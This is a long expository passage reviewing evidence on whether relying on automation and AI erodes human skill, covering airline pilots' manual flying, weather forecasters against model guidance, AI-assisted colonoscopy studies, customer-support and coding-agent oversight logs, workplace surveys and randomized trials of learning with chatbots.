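Larger studies suggest that hand-flying skills fade too. In Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues' *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, a European airline chose 57 of its pilots at random and put the test on their work schedules, which largely avoided the problem that confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. Late in a simulated flight, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to land by hand. Two needles showed the aircraft's deviation from the ideal path, and licensing rules allow up to one dot on the scale. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains exceeded that limit, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had over four times as many flying hours but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the past month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers.

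The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. *Flying the Needles* (2016) partly addresses these differences by comparing 126 randomly selected pilots, both captains and first officers, from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type predicted performance best, and recent practice mattered more than total flying hours or the time since flight school. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, also found that recent hand-flying influenced performance more than long-term experience did, especially in controlling airspeed.

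Casner's result may be more reassuring than Haslbeck's partly because its standard was looser. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, so a pilot could fail Haslbeck's test and pass theirs. They also described the pilots' hand-flying as rusty.

It is less clear how much of the decline in skill comes from automation. Long-haul pilots make few landings because each flight takes so long, so they would get little practice at landing even without an autopilot. Automation reduces that practice further. The most direct comparison is a 1995 simulator study by Veillette, which Haslbeck and colleagues describe. Pilots used to automated cockpits strayed significantly further from the ideal path than pilots used to conventional ones.

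Licensing standards can serve as a rough baseline, because every airline pilot once had to meet them. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline licence. This is better evidence of decline than a poor score on a new test, though people prepare for a licence test and may not prepare the same way for a researcher's simulator. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, Gillen's pilots also rated their skills higher than their flying justified. An airline therefore cannot rely on its pilots to report that they need practice.

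The training that pilots received long ago may explain why some skills last. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots first mastered hand-flying, and might not apply if flight schools taught less of it. Pilots who learned mainly in automated cockpits might never master it, and tests of older pilots would not reveal this "never-skilling". Haslbeck's results show no sign of the problem so far. The first officers, who were less than five years out of flight school on average, flew better than captains who had left it 25 years before. But the first officers also landed far more often, which could hide a weakness in their training.

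### A tail strike at East Midlands

Ebbatson recounts an accident that shows what poor hand-flying can lead to. The crew of an Airbus A321 returning to Nottingham East Midlands airport in fairly calm weather chose to fly the approach by hand. They left the flight director on but did not select its approach mode, so it gave no cue to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly too high. They noticed the mistake, switched the flight director off and continued on the basic instruments. They had enough distance left to recover, but the pilot could not hold a steady path and let the speed fall too far. To slow the descent, the pilot then had to raise the nose so high that the tail hit the runway.

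The official investigation, published in 2002, found no fault in the aircraft before the landing and concluded that the pilot's inadequate manual flying skill had contributed significantly to the accident. This is good evidence about that pilot's skill on the day, but it cannot show that automation had eroded it, because the pilot might never have flown well by hand. The first mistake also involved the automation, since the crew misjudged what the flight director would do in the mode they had left it in.

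Ebbatson's review of British accident and incident reports found many similar events. But investigators have to explain landings that went wrong, and they seldom examine hand-flown approaches that ended safely. We cannot tell from accident reports whether hand-flying skill is declining without also knowing how often pilots fly by hand and land safely.

According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article in the aviation training press, pilots avoid flying by hand because they do not want to trigger alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. At one large airline, 30 per cent of pilots made excessive, repeated rudder movements after switching off the autopilot during an approach. Pilots who expect to fly imprecisely by hand have a reason to leave the autopilot on, and the lost practice will probably make their manual flying worse.

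### What fades when pilots stop flying

Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) examined which thinking skills fade in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They compared eight pilots with recent airline experience, eight who had been away from flying for 6 to 12 months and eight away for 12 to 24 months. All 24 flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles and explained their reasoning.

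The pilots who had been away had the most trouble with the automation. They forgot which page of the flight computer held a piece of information, or how to engage the mode they wanted. They also seemed slower at gathering information, combining it and making estimates. But they still understood how an aircraft performs, knew the usual pattern of each phase of a flight and remembered the terrain around Phoenix. Their planning, prediction and communication also appeared less affected. All 24 pilots flew a stable approach and landed.

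In these results, general principles and knowledge of familiar places lasted, while exact details, such as a page, a mode or a safe speed, were easier to lose. The usual contrast between lasting hand skills and fading thinking skills therefore seems too simple. Forgetting a detail can make an otherwise intact skill unusable. One pilot knew that slowing down would help the aircraft climb faster but could not recall how slow was safe, and so had to refuse a request from air traffic control.

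Some errors were unrelated to time away. Half of the pilots made mistakes when programming a holding pattern, a loop flown while waiting for clearance. They included three of the eight current pilots, six of the eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months, and three of the eight who had been away longest. If Lubold and colleagues had tested only the pilots who had been away, they might have mistaken a common weakness for decay. Casner's study had no comparison group, so its results could be misread in the same way.

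Eleven of the pilots who had been away were tested again five months later. Six of them had programmed the hold wrongly the first time, and four of those now got it right, apparently because they remembered their mistake. Testing can therefore act as practice and hide decay. The groups were small, and the study measured the effect of not flying at all. A pilot who flies every week with the computer on would probably remember its pages and modes well, and might be weakest at the navigation the computer does.

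### Snellman's warning to forecasters

Computer models began to give weather forecasters in the United States useful guidance in the late 1950s. In 1972 the National Weather Service added model output statistics (MOS), a method that uses past weather records to turn a model's output into a local forecast, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain at a particular airport. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, warned that a forecaster could now come to work, accept this guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. Snellman, who was head of scientific services for the Weather Service's western region, called the habit "meteorological cancer" because it was growing slowly.

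Snellman blamed management as well as the computers. Forecasters could expect criticism if they departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom got praise if they were right. Some managers wanted to confine forecasters to the first few hours of the forecast and use the guidance unchanged after that. Snellman asked whether a forecaster who normally accepted the guidance could perform well in a critical situation, and compared this to sending an athlete into important games without practice. Bainbridge made much the same argument about plant operators six years later. Snellman also raised the problem of never-skilling by quoting a retired British forecaster, J. S. Sawyer, who doubted that newcomers gained the same insight into the atmosphere now that offices had given up their daily discussions of the weather map.

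Snellman had only thin evidence of decline. Forecasts for Chicago had become slightly less accurate over six years and then improved for two. He thought the forecasters might have grown reluctant to depart from the guidance, but said he needed more information to be confident. He also warned against reading too much into graphs of forecast accuracy, joking that someone could credit an earlier improvement in Chicago's forecasts to his having left the office.

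Snellman had better evidence that forecasters could recover. In December 1975, the western region began sending its offices a weekly table that ranked them by how much they had improved on the MOS rain forecasts. The forecasters' lead over MOS had been narrowing since 1972, but it widened that winter, and the region issued its best rain forecasts yet. Forecasters who had lost their skill could hardly have regained it within a few months, so most had probably been deferring to the guidance. However, Snellman had no comparison region, and that winter's weather may have favored human forecasters.

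Airport forecasts suggested that people were most useful for predicting low cloud and poor visibility. Between March and September 1976, MOS correctly predicted 11 per cent of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, while the forecasters predicted 28 per cent. For visibility below 3 miles, the figures were 13 per cent for MOS and about a third for the forecasters. These percentages do not include false alarms, which would count against a forecaster who predicted low cloud too often. The two sets of forecasts scored about equally under the Weather Service's own method, though Snellman considered the human ones more useful for aviation.

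### Forecasters against the guidance since then

If meteorological cancer had spread, forecasters should have improved less and less on the guidance. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, tested this at a US national forecast centre. They scored rain forecasts with the threat score, which is the number of places where heavy rain was both predicted and fell, divided by the number where it was predicted, fell, or both. A perfect forecast scores 1.

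In the two decades to 2012, the centre's next-day forecasts of at least an inch of rain scored 20 to 40 per cent higher than the two main US models. The better model's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, so the forecasters had to improve considerably to stay ahead. At its long-term rate of improvement, the model would have needed about 13 years to reach the forecasters' 2012 score, compared with 14 years in a similar calculation for 2001. The forecasters also nearly doubled their lead over the more accurate European model between 2008 and 2012, to as much as 15 per cent.

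The forecasters compared much less favourably with the best automated guidance. In 2012, an automated system that combined many model runs and corrected their usual errors predicted rain as well as the forecasters did, and its forecasts were ready an hour earlier. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected European forecast did better than the forecasters. Novak and colleagues concluded that it was premature to claim that human forecasters were better. On these scores, an office whose staff passed on the best guidance unchanged would have done as well as one whose staff used their own judgement.

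A forecaster's lead over the guidance can shrink even if her skill does not decline. If she and the guidance each have a typical error of 4 degrees, and their errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two has a typical error of 2.8 degrees, 29 per cent lower than the guidance alone. If the guidance's error falls to 2 degrees and hers stays at 4, the average's error falls to 1.8 degrees, only 11 per cent lower than the guidance alone.

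The record also cannot show that forecasters kept their unaided skill, because they always had the guidance. The centre's yearly rain scores had correlations of about 0.9 with those of the two US models. Forecasters may have become worse at reading the weather without a model even as their forecasts improved. To find out, researchers would have to ask them to forecast from observations alone, as Casner asked pilots to fly without the computer.

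Forecasters are most useful when the guidance is badly wrong. When they changed a MOS temperature forecast only slightly, they reduced its error by about 5 per cent. They rarely changed it by 8°F or more, but when they did, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15 per cent. This is the closest the record comes to a catch rate, but it covers only the changes they made, not the errors they missed. They could also compare MOS with several other models, and may have found some of the errors that way. When forecasting extreme rain (3 inches or more in a day), they improved considerably on individual models one day ahead but hardly at all three days ahead.

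Practice may explain why these forecasters did better against their guidance than pilots did against the standards for hand-flying. The forecasters drew rain maps by hand every working day and could soon see whether they had been right, whereas few pilots regularly fly without their aids. The centre's tools may also explain the difference. It had access to more models than most offices, and in 2004 it introduced software that let forecasters choose how much weight to give each model in their temperature forecasts. The results may therefore not apply to a local office with fewer models and less time.

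### AI weather models

Novak's scores end in 2012, before weather services began to use AI models that learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into operation in February 2025, and the US weather agency did the same that December. The older record cannot show whether forecasters can improve on these models or recognize when they are failing.

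By 2012 forecasters could no longer beat the best automated guidance on ordinary days, so averages over those days would reveal little. A better test would use rare, damaging weather, such as an unusual snowstorm over a city. Novak and colleagues point out that automated corrections work best on errors that recur often and work poorly when there are few past cases to learn from. A model trained on past weather could have the same difficulty with a storm unlike any in its training data. The test would need to count the automated failures that forecasters caught, the failures they missed, and the good forecasts they made worse.

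Forecasters may also have to learn a new set of errors when their model changes. Part of their skill is knowing how a particular model tends to go wrong, and in what weather, and this knowledge may not help much with a model that works differently. They would catch fewer errors at first, even if they understood the atmosphere as well as before. At Novak's centre, forecasters had several years to get used to the European model, and their lead over it grew during that time. If weather services replace their AI models every year or two, forecasters may not have long enough to learn how each one fails.

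## Workplace records and surveys of people who use AI

Casner's study of pilots lacked a baseline. Hospitals come closer to having one, because doctors record what they find in every examination. Researchers can compare a doctor's unaided results from before and after the hospital adopts an AI tool.

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI tools analyse the video as she works and mark anything that looks like a growth.

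### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that installed such a tool in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. After installation, the tool was on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists did without AI in the three months before installation with those done on "off" days in the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, while the doctors got used to the tool. All 19 were experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

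| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the patients were similar in both periods, the doctors missed about one in five of the people whose adenomas they would previously have found.

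That would matter to patients, but it would not necessarily be deskilling. These doctors had decades of practice, and after the AI arrived they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it. It seems unlikely that they forgot what an adenoma looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less thoroughly even when the AI is off. She would still know what to look for, and could perhaps quickly recover the habit of searching carefully.

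Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign explanation in a letter with the same title as the study. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus more on others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool fails. But the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else, so it cannot show that they reallocated their skill rather than losing some of it.

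### Other explanations for the fall

The two periods differed in more than the presence of AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Because screening had stopped, the doctors were not necessarily busier overall. They may have been seeing different patients, but the records give no reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

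The share of patients who were men rose from 38 per cent in the first period to 45 per cent in the second, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it, since doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones. For age alone to explain a fall of 6 points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 points, far more than a three-year change in the median suggests. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the estimated effect hardly changed.

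Adjustment can account only for recorded differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, suspects that other differences remain. She notes that the paper does not make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the patients in the second group to have no AI. The paper also lacks withdrawal times, which show how long a doctor spent inspecting the bowel while removing the scope, and a doctor who hurries finds less regardless of skill. Even if AI caused the fall, withdrawal times would help explain it, because they could show whether doctors were spending less time looking or missing more in the same time.

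The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. With its help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before it arrived. An earlier randomized trial had found that this tool raised detection by about a fifth. If it did the same in Poland, doctors would have found adenomas in only about 21 per cent of these patients without it. Either the doctors had become less careful on all days, or the new patients had fewer adenomas. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to compare similar centres that had no AI that winter.

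Detection fell at all four centres, but most at the two that had started with the highest rates. Among the five women endoscopists it fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and among the 14 men from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why detection fell most at the centres with the highest rates. Unless all four centres happened to have an unusually good autumn, it explains the overall fall less well, because the averages include the centres that started low.

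Margondai and colleagues report that some critics doubt doctors lost skill, because neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, fell significantly. The point about adenomas per colonoscopy is weak. That number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. It narrowly missed statistical significance because the count varies more from patient to patient. The point about advanced adenomas is more interesting, since doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. Advanced growths tend to be larger and easier to see, so a less attentive doctor might miss only the small ones. But advanced adenomas were so rare that a drop of a fifth in those too could easily have gone undetected in the study.

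Budzyń and colleagues suggest that their result could also change how people read the randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, patients in the trials' unaided groups got worse care than usual, which made the AI look better than it was. Zhou replies that this reading first requires checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had been using AI elsewhere. Replying to letters about their study, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

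### Attempts to find the effect elsewhere

The closest thing to such a trial so far did not find deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more, because the national registry records these without waiting for laboratory results. Yuichi Mori, a researcher at the University of Oslo, co-wrote both this study and the Polish one.

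| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 past colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the experienced doctors improved and three declined, as one would expect if the AI had no lasting effect and their results simply varied.

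The experienced doctors are the fairest comparison with the Polish doctors. The confidence interval for their change runs from a fall to about 23 per cent to a rise to about 31 per cent. A proportional drop as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The registry measure also ignores growths under 5 millimetres, so it would not show whether doctors had begun to miss them.

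Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the AI's mark might be strong while the tool is in use and fade soon after doctors stop using it. Another possible reason for the difference is that the AI did not help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. In a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital at Stanford, AI made no significant difference either, and the hospital stopped using it.

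Steady performance is not quite as reassuring among the less experienced doctors, who might be expected to improve over the roughly 17 months that passed, on average, between their first and last phases. A flat result could therefore hide some never-skilling, and Pedersen and colleagues had no group that trained without AI for comparison. They do cite a study by Schult and colleagues in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after the first 300 colonoscopies, which would leave less improvement to miss. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about any of those three.

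In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at how six endoscopists in Kraków performed on their own after some had trained with AI and others without. They concluded that AI had improved the trainees' later work, which is the opposite of never-skilling. But with six people, one gifted trainee in the AI group could produce the same result.

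The longest record is *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), which followed one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. It covered 4,712 colonoscopies, performed by 53 endoscopists according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over the three years. In those rooms, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, while those with low rates showed no significant change. The doctors used both kinds of room, so this resembles the Polish arrangement more than the Norwegian one, and it counts against the idea that mixing the two must erode unaided performance. But doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, and if AI was holding them back, they might have improved more without it.

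*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and found more large adenomas there too. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors by marking trivial growths, so that they overlook serious ones. If so, the harm came from deference and inattention while the AI was on, and the doctors' unaided skill could still be intact. However, the hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random, and statistical matching can miss whatever led a sicker patient to one room rather than another.

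Outside colonoscopy, direct evidence from medicine is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, searched for studies of whether doctors keep their skills after using AI and found only the Polish colonoscopy study. An older case from accounting is closer to classic deskilling. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) describes a 2018 study by information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated system (not an AI) for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The accountants had stopped doing the work entirely for years, while the Polish doctors still did it every week. A study of one group of accountants cannot establish how common such forgetting is or how soon it begins.

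### Customer support when the software fails

In at least one workplace, people who had used AI did better without it than they had before they started using it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI tool that read customer chats and suggested replies. With the tool, they solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

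The software occasionally failed and stopped giving suggestions. These outages were a small natural experiment because nobody had chosen which chats would go without AI. Workers who had been using the tool kept some of their gains during the outages, so they had apparently learned something from its suggestions.

The most obvious difference between the support workers and the Polish endoscopists is expertise. The support tool drew on the chats of the firm's best workers, and newcomers had a lot to learn from them. An endoscopist with 28 years of experience has little to learn from a box on a screen, so it mainly gives her a reason to relax. The dip in quality among the best support workers is consistent with this. But expertise cannot fully explain the difference, because the less experienced Norwegian doctors also did much better with AI and showed no clear gain once it was removed.

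The tasks also differ. Customers often ask the same questions, so a worker who has seen a good answer can reuse it when the tool is down. An endoscopist can't reuse an answer from the last patient, because much of her skill lies in patiently searching a bowel she has never seen before. If a tool takes over the searching, she gets less practice at the skill she will need when it is off.

What each tool shows its user may also matter. Neither tool explains its reasoning, but a suggested reply is a complete example of good work, and a support worker can notice which question comes first and how the reply calms an angry customer. The colonoscopy tool shows where a growth is, but not how a good endoscopist would have searched for it. A tool that also showed how to search might leave its user with more skill. These two studies cannot test this because they differ in expertise, task and tool, and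 a test would have to vary only what the tool displays.

The outages also don't show whether the workers had become better overseers. A worker who has learned the tool's phrases will answer faster when it fails, but she may also have learned its mistakes, which would be mis-skilling. To check, the firm would have had to measure how often workers rejected bad suggestions, which it couldn't do during an outage because the tool made no suggestions.

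### Watching an agent at work

Records of people supervising AI bear more directly on oversight. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which examined logs from Claude Code, its system for writing and running software. Users can approve each action before the system takes it, or let the system work and step in when something looks wrong. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

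On its own, this could be the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues described. But experienced users also interrupted the system more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (the work it does between user messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that as people gain experience, they stop checking every step and instead intervene when they see a need.

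That is plausible, and it may be a better use of attention than approving hundreds of harmless actions. It also puts users in the position of Bainbridge's plant operators. The logs record how often people stepped in, but not how many errors they should have stopped. For example, new users might face six errors in every 100 turns and stop five. If experienced users give the system harder work, it might make 12 errors in 100 turns, of which they stop nine. Their interruptions have nearly doubled, but their catch rate has fallen from 83 to 75 per cent. If the work were easier and the system made only ten errors, the same nine interruptions would mean the catch rate had risen to 90 per cent.

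People who reach 750 sessions are also not a random selection of those who started. Many are probably professional programmers, who may have interrupted more from their first week, while people who found the system hard to control may have given it up. Following the same users from the beginning would remove that problem. Somebody would still have to go through a sample of the sessions and mark the errors before anyone could calculate a catch rate. (Researchers can do this more easily in experiments, by planting the errors themselves.)

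### What people report about their own thinking

Most studies of AI at work rely on what people report about themselves. A much-cited example is a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. The participants described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI for their work. According to a summary by Margondai and colleagues, people who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Lee and colleagues also found that people who had more confidence in their own abilities reported more critical thinking.

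The survey measured how much critical thinking people reported doing on particular tasks. It did not test how well they could think, though many readers have taken its results as evidence that AI makes people think less well. Someone who trusts an AI to fix the grammar of an email may be sensible not to check the result closely. She would report high confidence and little critical thinking, but her ability to think critically about a contract that afternoon might be unaffected. If she trusts the AI equally with the contract, she is deferring to it and may miss an error she is able to recognize. The survey is useful evidence about when people check AI output, but it cannot show that their ability to check has declined.

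*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of students and staff at a German technical institute, conducted three times over about six months. Participation was voluntary, and the respondents changed between rounds, numbering 21 in the first, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. At least 15 of the people in the second round were new, and at least 13 of that round's 36 did not take part in the third. The share who used AI every day rose from 52 per cent (11 of 21) in the first round to 96 per cent (22 of 23) in the third. Some people no doubt took up AI in those months. But if people with little interest in AI were more likely to drop out, the share would have risen even if nobody had changed their habits.

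Hümmer and colleagues also gave participants four mathematical problems, which makes their study more informative than a questionnaire alone. Participants could use ChatGPT, and said whether they thought their answer was correct and whether they could prove it. Accuracy was 95 per cent on the easiest problem, which involved percentages, and 48 per cent on the hardest, which asked for the best solution under several constraints. On the hardest problem, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Participants were also less sure that they could prove an answer than that it was correct. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the difficult part of working with AI is now verifying a solution rather than producing one.

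These figures are weak evidence. The first three accuracy rates correspond to whole numbers of people out of 21, and the fourth to 11 people out of 23, so they may not all describe the same group. Only people who had used ChatGPT rated their confidence, whereas the accuracy figure seems to include everyone, so the gap between the two may partly reflect a difference between people. The fall from 95 to 48 per cent does not show a loss of skill, because it compares easy problems with hard ones, not earlier months with later ones. The study had no group without AI and let participants use it on the test, so it did not measure unaided performance. Hümmer and colleagues call the study a pilot and acknowledge that it cannot establish causes.

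### Worry among doctors and nurses

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77 per cent of doctors and 70 per cent of nurses in the United States said they were concerned about deskilling. The share of doctors who used AI at work several times a day had risen from 10 to 38 per cent in a year, and the share who never used it had fallen from 43 to 9 per cent. Wolters Kluwer sells information services to hospitals, so it has a commercial interest in how they think about AI. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses from online panels for the company over four days in March.

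Other surveys give very different figures.

- The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,692 physicians, of whom 88 per cent were concerned about skill loss. This figure includes those who were only "mildly" concerned.
- In a survey of clinicians that Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reported, 39 per cent expressed concern about relying too much on AI and losing clinical skills as a result.
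- The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US health system for military veterans, who were using AI in colonoscopy. A quarter worried about overreliance.

The surveys asked different questions, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong. People more readily report concern about deskilling when a question names it and asks how much it worries them, or offers "mildly concerned" as an answer, than when they have to pick it from a list of possible problems. A doctor may also worry about deskilling in the profession but not in herself. The veterans' endoscopists were less concerned than the doctors in the broader surveys, although the main evidence of a decline comes from their own speciality. They may have known from experience that the tool had not changed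 how they worked, or they may have missed a gradual change in how carefully they looked at the screen, which is hard to notice in oneself.

Early-career physicians were more concerned than others in the American Medical Association's survey. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a later survey in which physicians worried about AI's effect on newer employees. These findings are consistent with the worry about never-skilling. But younger doctors might also be more concerned because they have 30 more years of work ahead of them, even if they know no more than anyone else about how AI affects skill.

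### Feeling less skilled and being less skilled

People can lose skill without noticing, as Gillen's overconfident pilots suggest. An endoscopist gets particularly little feedback, because nothing that day shows her that she missed an adenoma. If the patient is found to have cancer years later, the endoscopist may never hear of it.

People may also report a loss of skill that has not happened. Before a doctor had AI support, she did not know when she had overlooked a small adenoma during a colonoscopy. Now the tool marks it on the screen as her camera moves past, and she may conclude that she is getting worse when she is only noticing what she always missed. In a survey she would report that her skills had declined, even though her unaided detection rate had not changed.

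These errors do not cancel out in a large survey, since there is no reason to expect them to be equally common. Asking more doctors would only measure more precisely how they feel. That is still useful to know, because doctors who worry about their skills may practise without AI and check its results more carefully, while those who feel secure may do neither. If the secure doctors are also the ones losing skill, a hospital that relies on doctors to ask for training will miss those who need it.

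Colonoscopy would be a good setting for testing whether doctors can judge changes in their own unaided skill, because the centres already have the records. They could ask each endoscopist to estimate her detection rate without AI, both now and a year ago, and compare her answers with the actual figures. This would take several hundred procedures per doctor, more than most of the Polish doctors did in the study. A doctor with a true rate of 25 per cent could easily find adenomas in anywhere from 17 to 33 of 100 colonoscopies, so chance alone could make her seem a third better or worse than she is.

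## Randomized trials of unaided skill after AI help

The Polish records don't show whether the doctors had changed or only their patients. Randomized trials avoid this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without AI. Random assignment should make the two groups roughly equal in talent and motivation, so if one group does clearly better, the likely reason is how its members practised.

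The AI group in a trial can score lower than the control group even if both groups improved. Suppose everyone can solve 50 per cent of the problems at the start. After an hour, the people who practised alone can solve 70 per cent and those who had AI can solve 60 per cent. The AI group would then score a seventh lower than the control group, despite having improved. People do not forget an established skill within an hour, so short trials reveal little about deskilling. They can show that people learned less with AI, which is how never-skilling would begin, or that people made less effort once the AI was removed.

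### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The trial's four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through exercises, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled one of the exercises.

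Only the exercise period differed between classes. Some classes had their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model (OpenAI's GPT-4) but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

| | Exercises | Exam, without AI |
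|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students who practised with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher on the exercises than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower on the exam. The exam gap was 5.4 marks out of 100, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 10 marks. Students who practised with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher on the exercises than students without AI, but there was no detectable difference between the two groups on the exam.

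The preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* found no clear sign that GPT Base did harm by teaching students wrong methods. The chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each exercise ten times, but the exam results did not clearly show students doing especially badly on the questions that matched those exercises. The chatbot's arithmetic slips also lowered exercise scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. Students knew enough arithmetic to catch many of the slips, so they had probably copied the answers without reading them closely.

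These students deferred to the chatbot first and learned less as a result. Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and students who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam results.

### Experienced programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

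The AI group averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI about 65. (The paper gives the gap as 17 per cent, but a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is closer to 15.) The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could explain. The group without AI scored higher even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task.

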